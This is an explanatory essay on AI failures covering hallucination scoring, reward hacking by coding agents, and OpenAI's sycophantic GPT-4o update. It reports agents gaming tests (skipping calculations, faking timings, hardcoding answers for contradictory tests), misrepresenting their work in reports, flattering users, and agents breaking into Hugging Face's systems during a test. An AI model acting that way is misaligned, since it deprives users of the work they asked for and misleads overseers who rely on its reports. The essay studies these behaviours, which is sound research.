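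Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. If tests deducted 3 points for a wrong answer, the same guess would score 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average, and abstaining would be better.

Suppose two chatbots take a test of 100 questions. Each can answer 60 correctly without guessing and has a 10 per cent chance of guessing right on each of the others. The table shows their expected results.

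| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |

If a test doesn't penalize falsehoods, the chatbot that states 36 of them gets the higher score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its guidelines suggest that an answer containing a falsehood may score higher than "I don't know".

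Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions for each question should state how confident the model must be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, the model should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess then has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right is above *t*. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2. They want to add these thresholds to the tests that developers already care about. They think a separate test for hallucination would do little if all the others still rewarded guessing.

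If this is right, the people who design and use these tests share the blame for the false birthday. Like the researchers who rewarded a boat for hitting targets, they have chosen a measure that favours something they do not want. But this part of the argument is weaker than the theorem about base models. The survey shows how tests are scored, but not how much less often chatbots would state falsehoods if the scoring changed. Developers also do not have to train a model with the scoring that outsiders use to rank it.

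Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the framework also leaves out some things that matter to users. It treats all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is mostly invented. It also measures an answer only against the prompt. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be true but useless. Letting a chatbot search the web helps with missing facts, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

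For similar reasons, a chatbot has no single hallucination rate. The rate depends partly on the questions, since large models seldom get well-known facts such as Einstein's birthday wrong. It also depends on what counts as a hallucination. *Machine Mirages* (Tembine, 2025) describes a set of tests called HALoGEN, which splits answers into separate factual claims and checks each against a reliable source. Another set, HalluLens, distinguishes answers that conflict with the user's input from answers that the training data do not support. The same chatbot could have quite different rates on the two sets.

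### Whether "hallucination" is the right word

Kalai and colleagues accept that a chatbot's hallucinations are fundamentally different from human ones, which are a kind of perceptual experience. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that people should stop using the word for chatbots. According to *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, they think chatbots produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, meaning statements made without regard for the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a student bluffing through a seminar doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater call bullshit "soft" if it involves only this indifference, and "hard" if the speaker also means to deceive people about what he is doing. They are confident that chatbots produce at least the soft kind.

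They hold that a chatbot is working normally when it states falsehoods. The same process that produced 3 July for Kalai also produces the right date for Einstein, and they count the right answer as bullshit too.

*ChatGPT is not bullshit*, in Times Higher Education, replies that Hicks, Humphries and Slater misunderstand both the philosophy and the technology, and stresses that Frankfurt's project was a moral one. We can blame the bluffing student for not caring, because he could have done the reading, but it would be odd to blame a chatbot in the same way. They can answer that soft bullshit requires no intentions, since a system without intentions trivially does not intend to tell the truth. But a thermometer doesn't intend to tell the truth either, and it can still be wrong because its makers built it to be accurate. So unless error requires caring about the truth, whether chatbots make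 errors when they state falsehoods depends on whether developers build them to be accurate.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that chatbots do not make errors when they state falsehoods against their designers' goals. It says human feedback rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone rather than truth, so training does not push a model towards true statements. The claim about training is too strong, because people who rate answers can recognise some falsehoods and mark them down, which may be how feedback reduced common misconceptions. Right-or-wrong tests also favour truth, since only true answers earn points, but they give a false answer the same score as an honest "I don't know".

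The claim is more plausible when raters cannot check an answer. A rater choosing between "3 July" and "I don't know" may prefer the date because it looks more helpful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a measure of indifference to truth, the Bullshit Index, and reports that training on human feedback is associated with greater indifference. It also reports more *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a chatbot might say that a fund gained 12 per cent last year without mentioning that it lost 40 per cent the year before. This is compatible with the evidence that feedback reduces some falsehoods, because a chatbot can state fewer falsehoods while misleading people more often.

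Hicks, Humphries and Slater also compare the development of ChatGPT to artificial selection and conclude that its function is to imitate human speech. That fits a base model fairly well. But if post-training changes the weights because the changes lead to correct answers, then by the same reasoning giving correct answers becomes part of the chatbot's function, and it fails at that function when it states a false birthday. How far this is true will vary by chatbot and subject, since developers can reward accuracy only where somebody can check it.

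The dispute is partly about the effects of the words. Times Higher Education reports that Hicks, Humphries and Slater hoped their label would discourage students from using chatbots. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks when it is a good idea to call bullshit on an AI program. "Hallucination" may suggest that a chatbot needs better information, while "bullshit" may suggest that nothing will make it reliable. Neither suggestion fits the birthday case well, since the simplest remedy would be to reward the chatbot for saying that it does not know. Other writers prefer "confabulation" or "fabrication", and Tembine finds no agreement on what any of these terms means.

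### Consistent and random error

DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date each time. A model that gave 3 July every time would be no more accurate, but its failure would be of another kind. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this difference. They wanted to know whether more capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and divide its error into two parts:

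error = bias² + variance

Bias reflects how far the model's average answer is from the target, and variance reflects how much its individual answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0 (completely consistent) to 1 (completely random).

The *Brier measure* is one way to calculate errors. Take a question with four options, of which A is correct. The target is (1, 0, 0, 0), and an answer of B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The error is the sum of the squared differences, so any wrong answer has an error of 2 and a right one has an error of 0.

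A model that always answers B has an error of 2. Its average answer is also B, so the variance is 0 and the error is wholly consistent. A second model answers A half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the three wrong options. Its average error is 1, and its average answer is (½, ⅙, ⅙, ⅙). The squared distance between that average and the target is ¼ + 3 × 1/36 = ⅓, which is the consistent part of the error. The remaining ⅔ is variance, the random part. The second model has a smaller error than the first, but a larger share of it is random.

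The result depends on the measure. The simpler 0/1 measure treats the model's most common answer as its average. For the second model that answer is A, which is correct, so all of its error counts as random. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a third measure, based on the logarithms of probabilities, but found similar patterns with all three.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about AI safety. On one question about being disconnected, which they chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time.

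The clearest finding is that errors were more random when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question also had much more random error than shorter ones, with similar accuracy, so the pattern is not only due to harder questions leading to longer reasoning. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to be more random, although this trend was noisy. In small networks trained to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function, bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew.

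Averaging several answers reduces random error but not consistent error. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. Averaging four answers from the model that is right half the time lowers the variance from ⅔ to ⅙ but leaves the consistent error at ⅓. Averaging works for exam questions, but a system that has deleted a file may be unable to try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks may favour this conclusion, because each had a clear target and, they believe, none involved a badly specified reward. They expect consistent error to dominate where the training objective is wrong. For example, a boat that circles in a lagoon on every run makes a consistent error if the target is to finish the race.

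The split also requires someone to choose the target beforehand. Suppose the answer key for the four-option question was wrong and the correct answer was B. The model that always answers B then makes no error. The other model's answers vary as much as before, but their average is now further from the target, so the random share of its error falls from 67 to 40 per cent. Hägele and colleagues had no target for open-ended safety questions, so they could measure only how much the answers varied.

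The pattern of errors also depends on what one records. DeepSeek-V3's three answers look like scattered guesses if the target is Kalai's true birthday. But if the target is to admit ignorance, and one records only whether the model gave a date, it made the same error all three times.

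## Coding agents that know what was wanted

A *coding agent*, a language model that can also edit files and run programs, can often describe correctly what its user wants and then deliver something else. By contrast, a chatbot that states a wrong birthday may be unable to produce the right one, and the racing boat's training contained no information about what people want from a race.

METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, published many such cases in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. The tasks were in software development and AI research, and METR had tried them out on people and other models to make sure the instructions were clear. One task was to write a program that does a certain calculation as fast as possible. METR's scoring program compared the result with the correct answer and measured the time taken. OpenAI's model o3 wrote a program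 that skipped the calculation, returned the answer the scoring program had already worked out, and interfered with the timing so that it appeared to take almost no time.

METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploit matched what the user wanted.

METR found exploits in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate above 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, they occurred in every run. Exploits may have been easier to find on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program, but the tasks may also have been harder. The true rates could be higher, because when METR tried its two detection methods on another model's runs, each missed cases that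 the other caught.

METR also ran one of the tasks twenty times with each of several added instructions. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned an exploit in most runs. It planned one in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, although METR expects that o3 could tell the scenario was contrived. People who attempted METR's tasks earned more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who used an exploit of this kind.

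### Tests that contradict the task

METR had to decide case by case whether a high score came from an exploit or a clever solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that no honest solution can pass. Programmers check code with *unit tests*, which run it on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *ImpossibleBench* takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written description. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. An agent that follows the description will fail that test, so any pass must come from a shortcut, such as a line of code that gives the wrong answer only for 7.

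The agent had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the description. GPT-5 still passed 76 per cent of the impossible versions of real software repairs when one expected value was wrong. When two tests required different results for the same input, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and o3 passed 49 per cent. No ordinary function can satisfy two such tests, so some agents wrote code that returned different results for the same input on successive calls. GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of short programming puzzles with one wrong expected value.

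All these models are now old, but newer ones also take such shortcuts. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models twenty small tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the task's description. For example, one task was to recognise phrases that read the same backwards, ignoring punctuation and capitals, but a test required the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti counted a run as cheating if the agent edited the test file or its code passed the contradictory test.

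| Model | Runs with cheating, out of 120 | Of these, runs in which the agent clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The researchers added Kimi and Gemini after finishing their preregistered study. Claude helped them write the data-collection code, and they released the transcripts so others could check the results.

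Cheating rates vary a great deal between sets of tasks, so a model has no single cheating rate, just as a chatbot has no single hallucination rate. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a cheating probability of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 75 per cent for Gemini and 78 per cent for Grok on CheatBench, a collection from the Center for AI Safety. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found rates of 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

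### Eleven hours or 270

Whether an exploit counts as a failure can greatly change a measurement of a model's ability. METR summarises that ability by the model's *50% time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this from more than a hundred coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

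Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves three honestly, passes four by exploiting the scoring and fails three. If the exploits count as failures, its success rate is 30 per cent, so its time horizon is probably below eight hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is above eight hours. If METR discards the exploit runs, three of the remaining six runs are successes, and the horizon is about eight hours.

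METR (2026) faced this choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
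| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts these runs as failures, but it did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data at all for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. (OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication, but METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

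Other tests have the same problem. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. On average they passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating.

None of the three treatments is obviously right, because an exploit provides little evidence about what the model could have done honestly. Similarly, a teacher learns something about a pupil's arithmetic if the pupil tries her best and gets a sum wrong, but almost nothing if she copies the answer from a neighbour. Counting exploits as failures shows users how often they would have received what they asked for, but it may underestimate what the model can do.

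### Butter and margarine

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list, followed by a detective who writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record, and the detective should correct it. But if the shopping list says "butter" and the man buys margarine, he can't fix the mistake by changing the list. Anscombe called this a mistake in performance.

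A coding agent can go wrong in both ways, because it produces code that should match a request and a report that should match the code. Kimi K3 broke the specification in 83 of Ozer and Nti's runs but usually reported this accurately. In 64 of its 120 runs, Gemini falsely stated or implied that its code followed the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol often reported truthfully that all five tests passed, but this was paltering because it did not explain how they came to pass. In one run, Qwen's reasoning dismissed the written description as "misleading/wrong" and treated the tests as correct, which resembles changing the shopping list.

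The man makes a mistake in performance only if he was trying to follow the list. If he bought margarine on purpose and kept the change, it would be odd to call that a mistake. The psychologist James Reason separated such cases in *Human Error* (1990). He defined an *error* as a failure of a planned action to achieve what the person intended. Errors include slips and lapses, in which someone carries out a good plan wrongly or forgets part of it, and mistakes, in which the plan itself is inadequate. A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a rule or a safe practice. A driver who speeds because he didn't notice the speed-limit sign makes an error, while one who sees the sign but speeds because he is late for work commits a violation. Reason didn't think violations were always blameworthy, since some rules are bad or impossible to follow.

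Much of the evidence about coding agents fits violation better than error. Ozer and Nti had two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, read the agents' reasoning, the text that an agent generates while working on a task. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the agents, so it judged its own runs too, though it did not see the models' names. In 454 of the 467 runs with cheating, both judges found that the agent had recognised the conflict between the test and the specification in its reasoning. In 161 runs the agent called its approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 163 it considered whether someone would notice. Two of the developers provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the true numbers may be higher.

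The same pattern can have serious consequences outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed their motive. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, that motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

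Other cases are harder to classify. One of METR's tasks allowed only a small set of operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR left this task out of its examples because it could not tell whether the models had learned to break the rule or had forgotten it. Forgetting it would be a lapse in Reason's terms. On another task, agents often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking but doubted whether it was cheating. It seems to combine an attempted violation with a false belief that the file existed.

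Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from relying on outdated option names. A faulty test passed only if the old name took priority over the new one. The agent wrote code to satisfy the test, saying that older programs still needed to work. The researchers could not tell whether it had invented this justification or misunderstood the task. Claude Opus 4, acting as a monitor, accepted the explanation.

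### Instructions that invite the shortcut

Ozer and Nti's instructions contributed to the cheating. Ozer and Nti told the agent to implement the function according to its specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. One test contradicted the specification, so the agent could pass every test only by breaking the specification. The agent might have wrongly judged, without any disobedience, that the tests mattered more, which would be a mistake in Reason's sense.

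The researchers then added a short passage saying that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in any of 280 further runs, and in 279 of them the agent left the faulty test failing and reported the problem. Zhong and colleagues also found that wording had a large effect. On short puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 per cent of the time under loose instructions. Under the strictest instructions, which told the models to stop if a test was flawed, the rates fell to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3.

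Conflicting instructions can't explain all of the cheating, though. One of Zhong and colleagues' loose versions asked only for code that followed the specification and didn't mention passing the tests, yet cheating rates still exceeded 85 per cent. The agents did get repeated feedback about failed tests, which may have suggested that passing them mattered. On the software repairs, the strict instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent. Giving it a way to hand the task to a person reduced the rate to 9 per cent, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In Kouremetis's study, increasingly severe prohibitions reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent on average but increased it in four models.

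The agents' reports are also hard to explain as the result of an innocent misreading. An agent that thought the user wanted it to pass the tests would have no reason to hide how it had passed them. Yet in 159 of the 467 runs with cheating, the agent recognised the conflict while reasoning, then either left it out of its report or misrepresented the code. Telling agents that a human auditor would review every change reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating from 97 to 75 per cent of runs and Kimi's from 95 to 43 per cent. However, the warning hardly affected DeepSeek and Qwen, and it might also have worked by suggesting that the rules were important.

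Knowing what stopped the cheating is useful because engineers choose remedies partly by cause. A better road sign helps a driver who didn't see the speed limit, while a speed camera is meant for one who did. But a driver who ignored a small sign may obey a large one, so the remedy doesn't show whether an act was an error or a violation. For the same reason, Google's choice of repair couldn't show whether its translation program contained an error.

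Some exploits may not break any rule. METR suggests that models may treat a task as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, especially in cybersecurity, where the task already calls for hacking. An agent can also break a rule while doing what the user would have wanted. In one of Zhong and colleagues' runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a false statement in a test and reversed it, although it had been told not to edit tests. A programmer who knew the test was wrong might well have made the same change.

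### Whether stating a norm is understanding it

Violations in Reason's sense are deliberate, so calling an exploit a violation implies that the agent had some understanding of the rule when it acted. The answer "no" from o3, even ten times out of ten, is weak evidence of that understanding. METR asked its question after o3 had produced its plan, and a model trained on a lot of text about cheating could call the plan improper even if that judgment played no part in producing it.

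What models write about shortcuts can also be a poor guide to what they do. Ozer and Nti gave each model 200 written dilemmas in which it could choose an honest option or a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut, and it usually gave moral reasons when asked to assume human impulses. But it cheated in 86 per cent of its coding runs. It may know the norm and break it, or training may have produced separate habits of writing about honesty and making tests pass, with little connection between them.

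Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a case that fits neither description well. They trained small models on programming tasks with a scoring program that the models could exploit. After training, one model could still identify the exploits as reward hacks, but described its own use of them as a way to *prevent* reward hacking. The model is wrong about its own conduct if this explanation is sincere, but the explanation may just be wording that training favoured, in which case it is not evidence of what the model understands.

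Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about goals applies here too. An agent's answers and written reasoning are part of its behaviour, so several incompatible accounts of what it wants can fit them. But the answers and reasoning can make some accounts much less plausible, as the wall in CoinRun did. Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence than an answer it gives afterwards. A change in the instructions that changes the code is better evidence still, because a model that could only recite the norm would not adjust its code to match. When Ozer and Nti stated which requirement took priority, every model they tested acted accordingly, on tasks as different as binary search and converting temperatures.

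That is enough to say that the agent "knew what was wanted" in the ordinary sense. It doesn't show that the agent cares about the norm, so someone who agrees with Haugeland or Smith can still deny that it commits violations in the full human sense. But the racing boat is usually excused because it had no information about what its designers wanted, and that excuse doesn't apply to an agent that states a requirement in its reasoning and then writes code that breaks it.

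### Permission during training

The models METR tested were not being trained during its tests, so high scores there did not reinforce their behavior. METR infers that they had learned to exploit scoring programs earlier, in training that rewarded it. Exploiting scoring programs is therefore the weights' function by the standard of selection, just as blocking fraud warnings is the filter's.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks (The Decoder, *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*). They found that models that learn such tricks can also start to deceive people and sabotage work. Strict instructions against the tricks made this more likely, while telling the model during training that they were acceptable made it less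 likely. This suggests that the difference between breaking a rule and doing something permitted is not only a matter of description, because it affects what else a model learns.

Suppose two copies of a model receive the same reward for the same exploit, but one was told not to use it and the other was told it could. Training strengthens whatever tendencies led to the exploit. In the first copy, these may include a tendency to disregard instructions, which could affect its behaviour on other tasks. The second copy can earn the reward while following its instructions. This would explain Anthropic's result, and it would mean that training on the same code can affect a model differently depending on whether its instructions allowed that code.

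The wider effects seem to depend on the training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but, unlike training on bad advice, did not make models broadly malicious.

Giving permission in this way is called *inoculation prompting*, and it has limits. Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science blog that it can be hard to predict which wording will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment, so a model may behave well until something in its context triggers the old behaviour.

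In Hu and colleagues' experiments, prohibiting exploits while continuing to reward them delayed and reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it, and the models' reasoning often hid the exploits or presented them as legitimate. METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches an exploit may teach it to use exploits that the monitor misses. It suggests instead using the monitor to find faults in the scoring program and fixing them, so that the exploits no longer earn a reward.

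## A chatbot update that passed its tests

Developers can repair a faulty reward only once they notice the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, after tests and a user trial gave good results. Four days later the company began to withdraw the update because the chatbot had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it should have been honest.

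### A written rule and a new reward

OpenAI had already stated that it did not want this. The 11 April version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, came out two weeks before the update and has a section called "Don't be sycophantic". The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. When users ask for criticism of their work, the chatbot should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that ignores the traditional pattern of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. A reply that praises the poem without mentioning the syllables breaks the rule. OpenAI acknowledged in the *Model Spec* that its models did not yet fully follow the document.

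OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which measure things such as whether answers are correct, fit the Model Spec and appeal to users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

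An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. A user plans to spend his savings on a café in a street with no passers-by. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on expected thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. With a 20 per cent weight on thumbs-up, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If the designers raise that weight to 50 per cent, without changing either signal or deciding to reward flattery, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65.

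Before the release, OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users given the new version in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the test and trial results and released the update because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

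The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The chatbot was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

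### Where the gaps opened

OpenAI wanted frank answers and had written this down, so the failure did not come from an unstated wish. The design specification departed from the ideal one when the written rule became only one of several influences on the reward. The weights then seem to have matched the design specification fairly well, because a reward that gives more weight to users' approval would be expected to produce flattery. So training probably worked, as it did with the racing boat. This diagnosis is tentative, because OpenAI called its own assessment early and added that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had made the flattery worse in some cases.

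The user trial was poorly suited to exposing the fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. If people like flattery, training on their approval will produce it, and a trial that counts their approval will look like a success. An independent check would have needed other evidence, such as whether the man with the café was still glad of the advice six months later. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

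Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* classifies the episode as reward hacking, in which the AI "exploits the feedback mechanism". The classification seems right, because the replies apparently scored well without doing what OpenAI intended. But "exploits" suggests that the model had worked out how to manipulate the ratings, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives evidence of that. Training would have made flattering replies more likely even if nothing in the network represented the ratings.

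Many of the replies probably succeeded at telling users what they wanted to hear. But they failed by the standard of the Model Spec, and advice that encourages someone to act on impulse can also fail by the standard of that person's well-being. Releasing the update was an ordinary human mistake, because people had the evidence and weighed it badly. OpenAI also had more warning than the researchers who trained the boat, since it knew that sycophancy was a risk and its testers had noticed something odd.

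### Cases that written rules leave open

Even a rule that designers follow faithfully may not tell them what they want in a particular case. Turing agreed with critics of machine intelligence that no set of rules can cover every eventuality. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault might show both at once. The driver can decide that stopping is safest, but this decision may cause another problem later.

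OpenAI handles many conflicts by ranking its rules. Its platform rules override developers' instructions, which override users' instructions. Users can explicitly set aside the default rule against sycophancy, so a nervous best man could ask for only encouragement about his speech. The chatbot must not tell white lies to make people feel better, but it should lie rather than reveal confidential information. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether the chatbot has recently seen a phrase that is in its secret instructions, and the approved answer is "NO".

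In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts that such rules do not resolve. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph stating, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs. The researchers also added versions in which the user clearly leaned towards one of the values, and ended up with more than 410,000 requests, including a varied subset of about 300,000.

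Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposed to a value) to 6 (strongly in favour of it). The measure of disagreement was the standard deviation of the scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. For example, six scores of 5 and six of 2 give a standard deviation of 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

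The companies want different things, so two models may disagree even though each does what its makers intended, and the 70,000 cases are therefore not all faults in written specifications. Disagreement among the five OpenAI models is better evidence of such faults, because they came from the same company, whose specification was the only detailed one then public. Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge whether the five models' answers complied with that specification. For 1.1 per cent of a random sample of requests, a majority of the judges found a violation or an unclear case in all five answers. The figure was 5.1 per cent for requests on which the five models disagreed strongly.

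If five models give very different answers to a request and all of them break the rules, perhaps no answer could satisfy the rules. Zhang and colleagues found such requests, for information that had legitimate research uses but might also be dangerous. Refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions, and answering broke a safety rule. But the five models might also share a defect from their training, so a joint failure doesn't prove that the rules conflict.

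The rules can also permit too much. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, and the judges found that all of them had complied with the specification. Some of the models also suggested safer ways for the user to protect himself. OpenAI would presumably prefer those answers, but the specification did not distinguish them from plain refusals.

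### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose OpenAI had tested its update for sycophancy and found none. If a chatbot fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Solving for *p* gives

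*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

3,000 clean tests still allow a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean a million failures in a billion uses. OpenAI said 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so two messages from each of them would make a billion uses. The true failure rate may be far below 1 in 1,000, or zero, but 3,000 tests cannot establish that. Lowering the upper bound to one failure in a billion would take three billion clean tests.

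The formula applies only if the tests are a random sample of what users will do. A thousand rewordings of one question are not a thousand independent tests. Tests can also become unrepresentative as people change what they use a chatbot for, which is a form of distribution shift. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Even a large set of tests drawn from the previous year's conversations would have included few such requests.

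Testers can do better than random sampling if they know which failure to look for. Someone who suspects that a chatbot flatters users may learn more by submitting ten bad poems than by asking a thousand arithmetic questions. Targeted tests like this help find failures that somebody has thought of, but a clean result on bad poems doesn't put an upper limit on how often the chatbot fails on other requests.

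### Turing's sixteen-figure numbers

A few tests would be enough if they revealed a simple pattern that held for all inputs. Turing described a program that seems to rule out this approach in general. He had set it up on the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage, and it replied to any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict what it would do with a number they had not tried. At two seconds each, trying every sixteen-digit number would take about 600 million years.

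Turing was answering the claim that people cannot be machines because no laws govern their behaviour. His program followed exact laws, but a person who saw only its replies would not find them. Testers may therefore be unable to predict a program's behaviour from its past outputs, even if the program is small and has no random element.

With enough patience, Turing could have worked out any reply from the program itself. Developers can likewise compute a network's answer to any one input from its weights, but the weights don't give them a rule they can read and compare with their intentions. Turing presumably wrote his program to be hard to predict, whereas trained networks usually treat similar inputs alike, which makes them easier to test in that respect. Success on one request for career advice is therefore some evidence about the next. Such evidence can mislead, as it did when an invisible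 change to a picture of a panda caused a network to label it a "gibbon".

### Recognising a right answer

A test also requires someone who can tell whether the output is right. Software engineers call the difficulty of telling the *oracle problem*. It is easy to check factorial(5) by hand, but much harder to say what a chatbot should reply to someone who submits the first chapter of a novel, because readers differ on how good the chapter is and how bluntly to say so.

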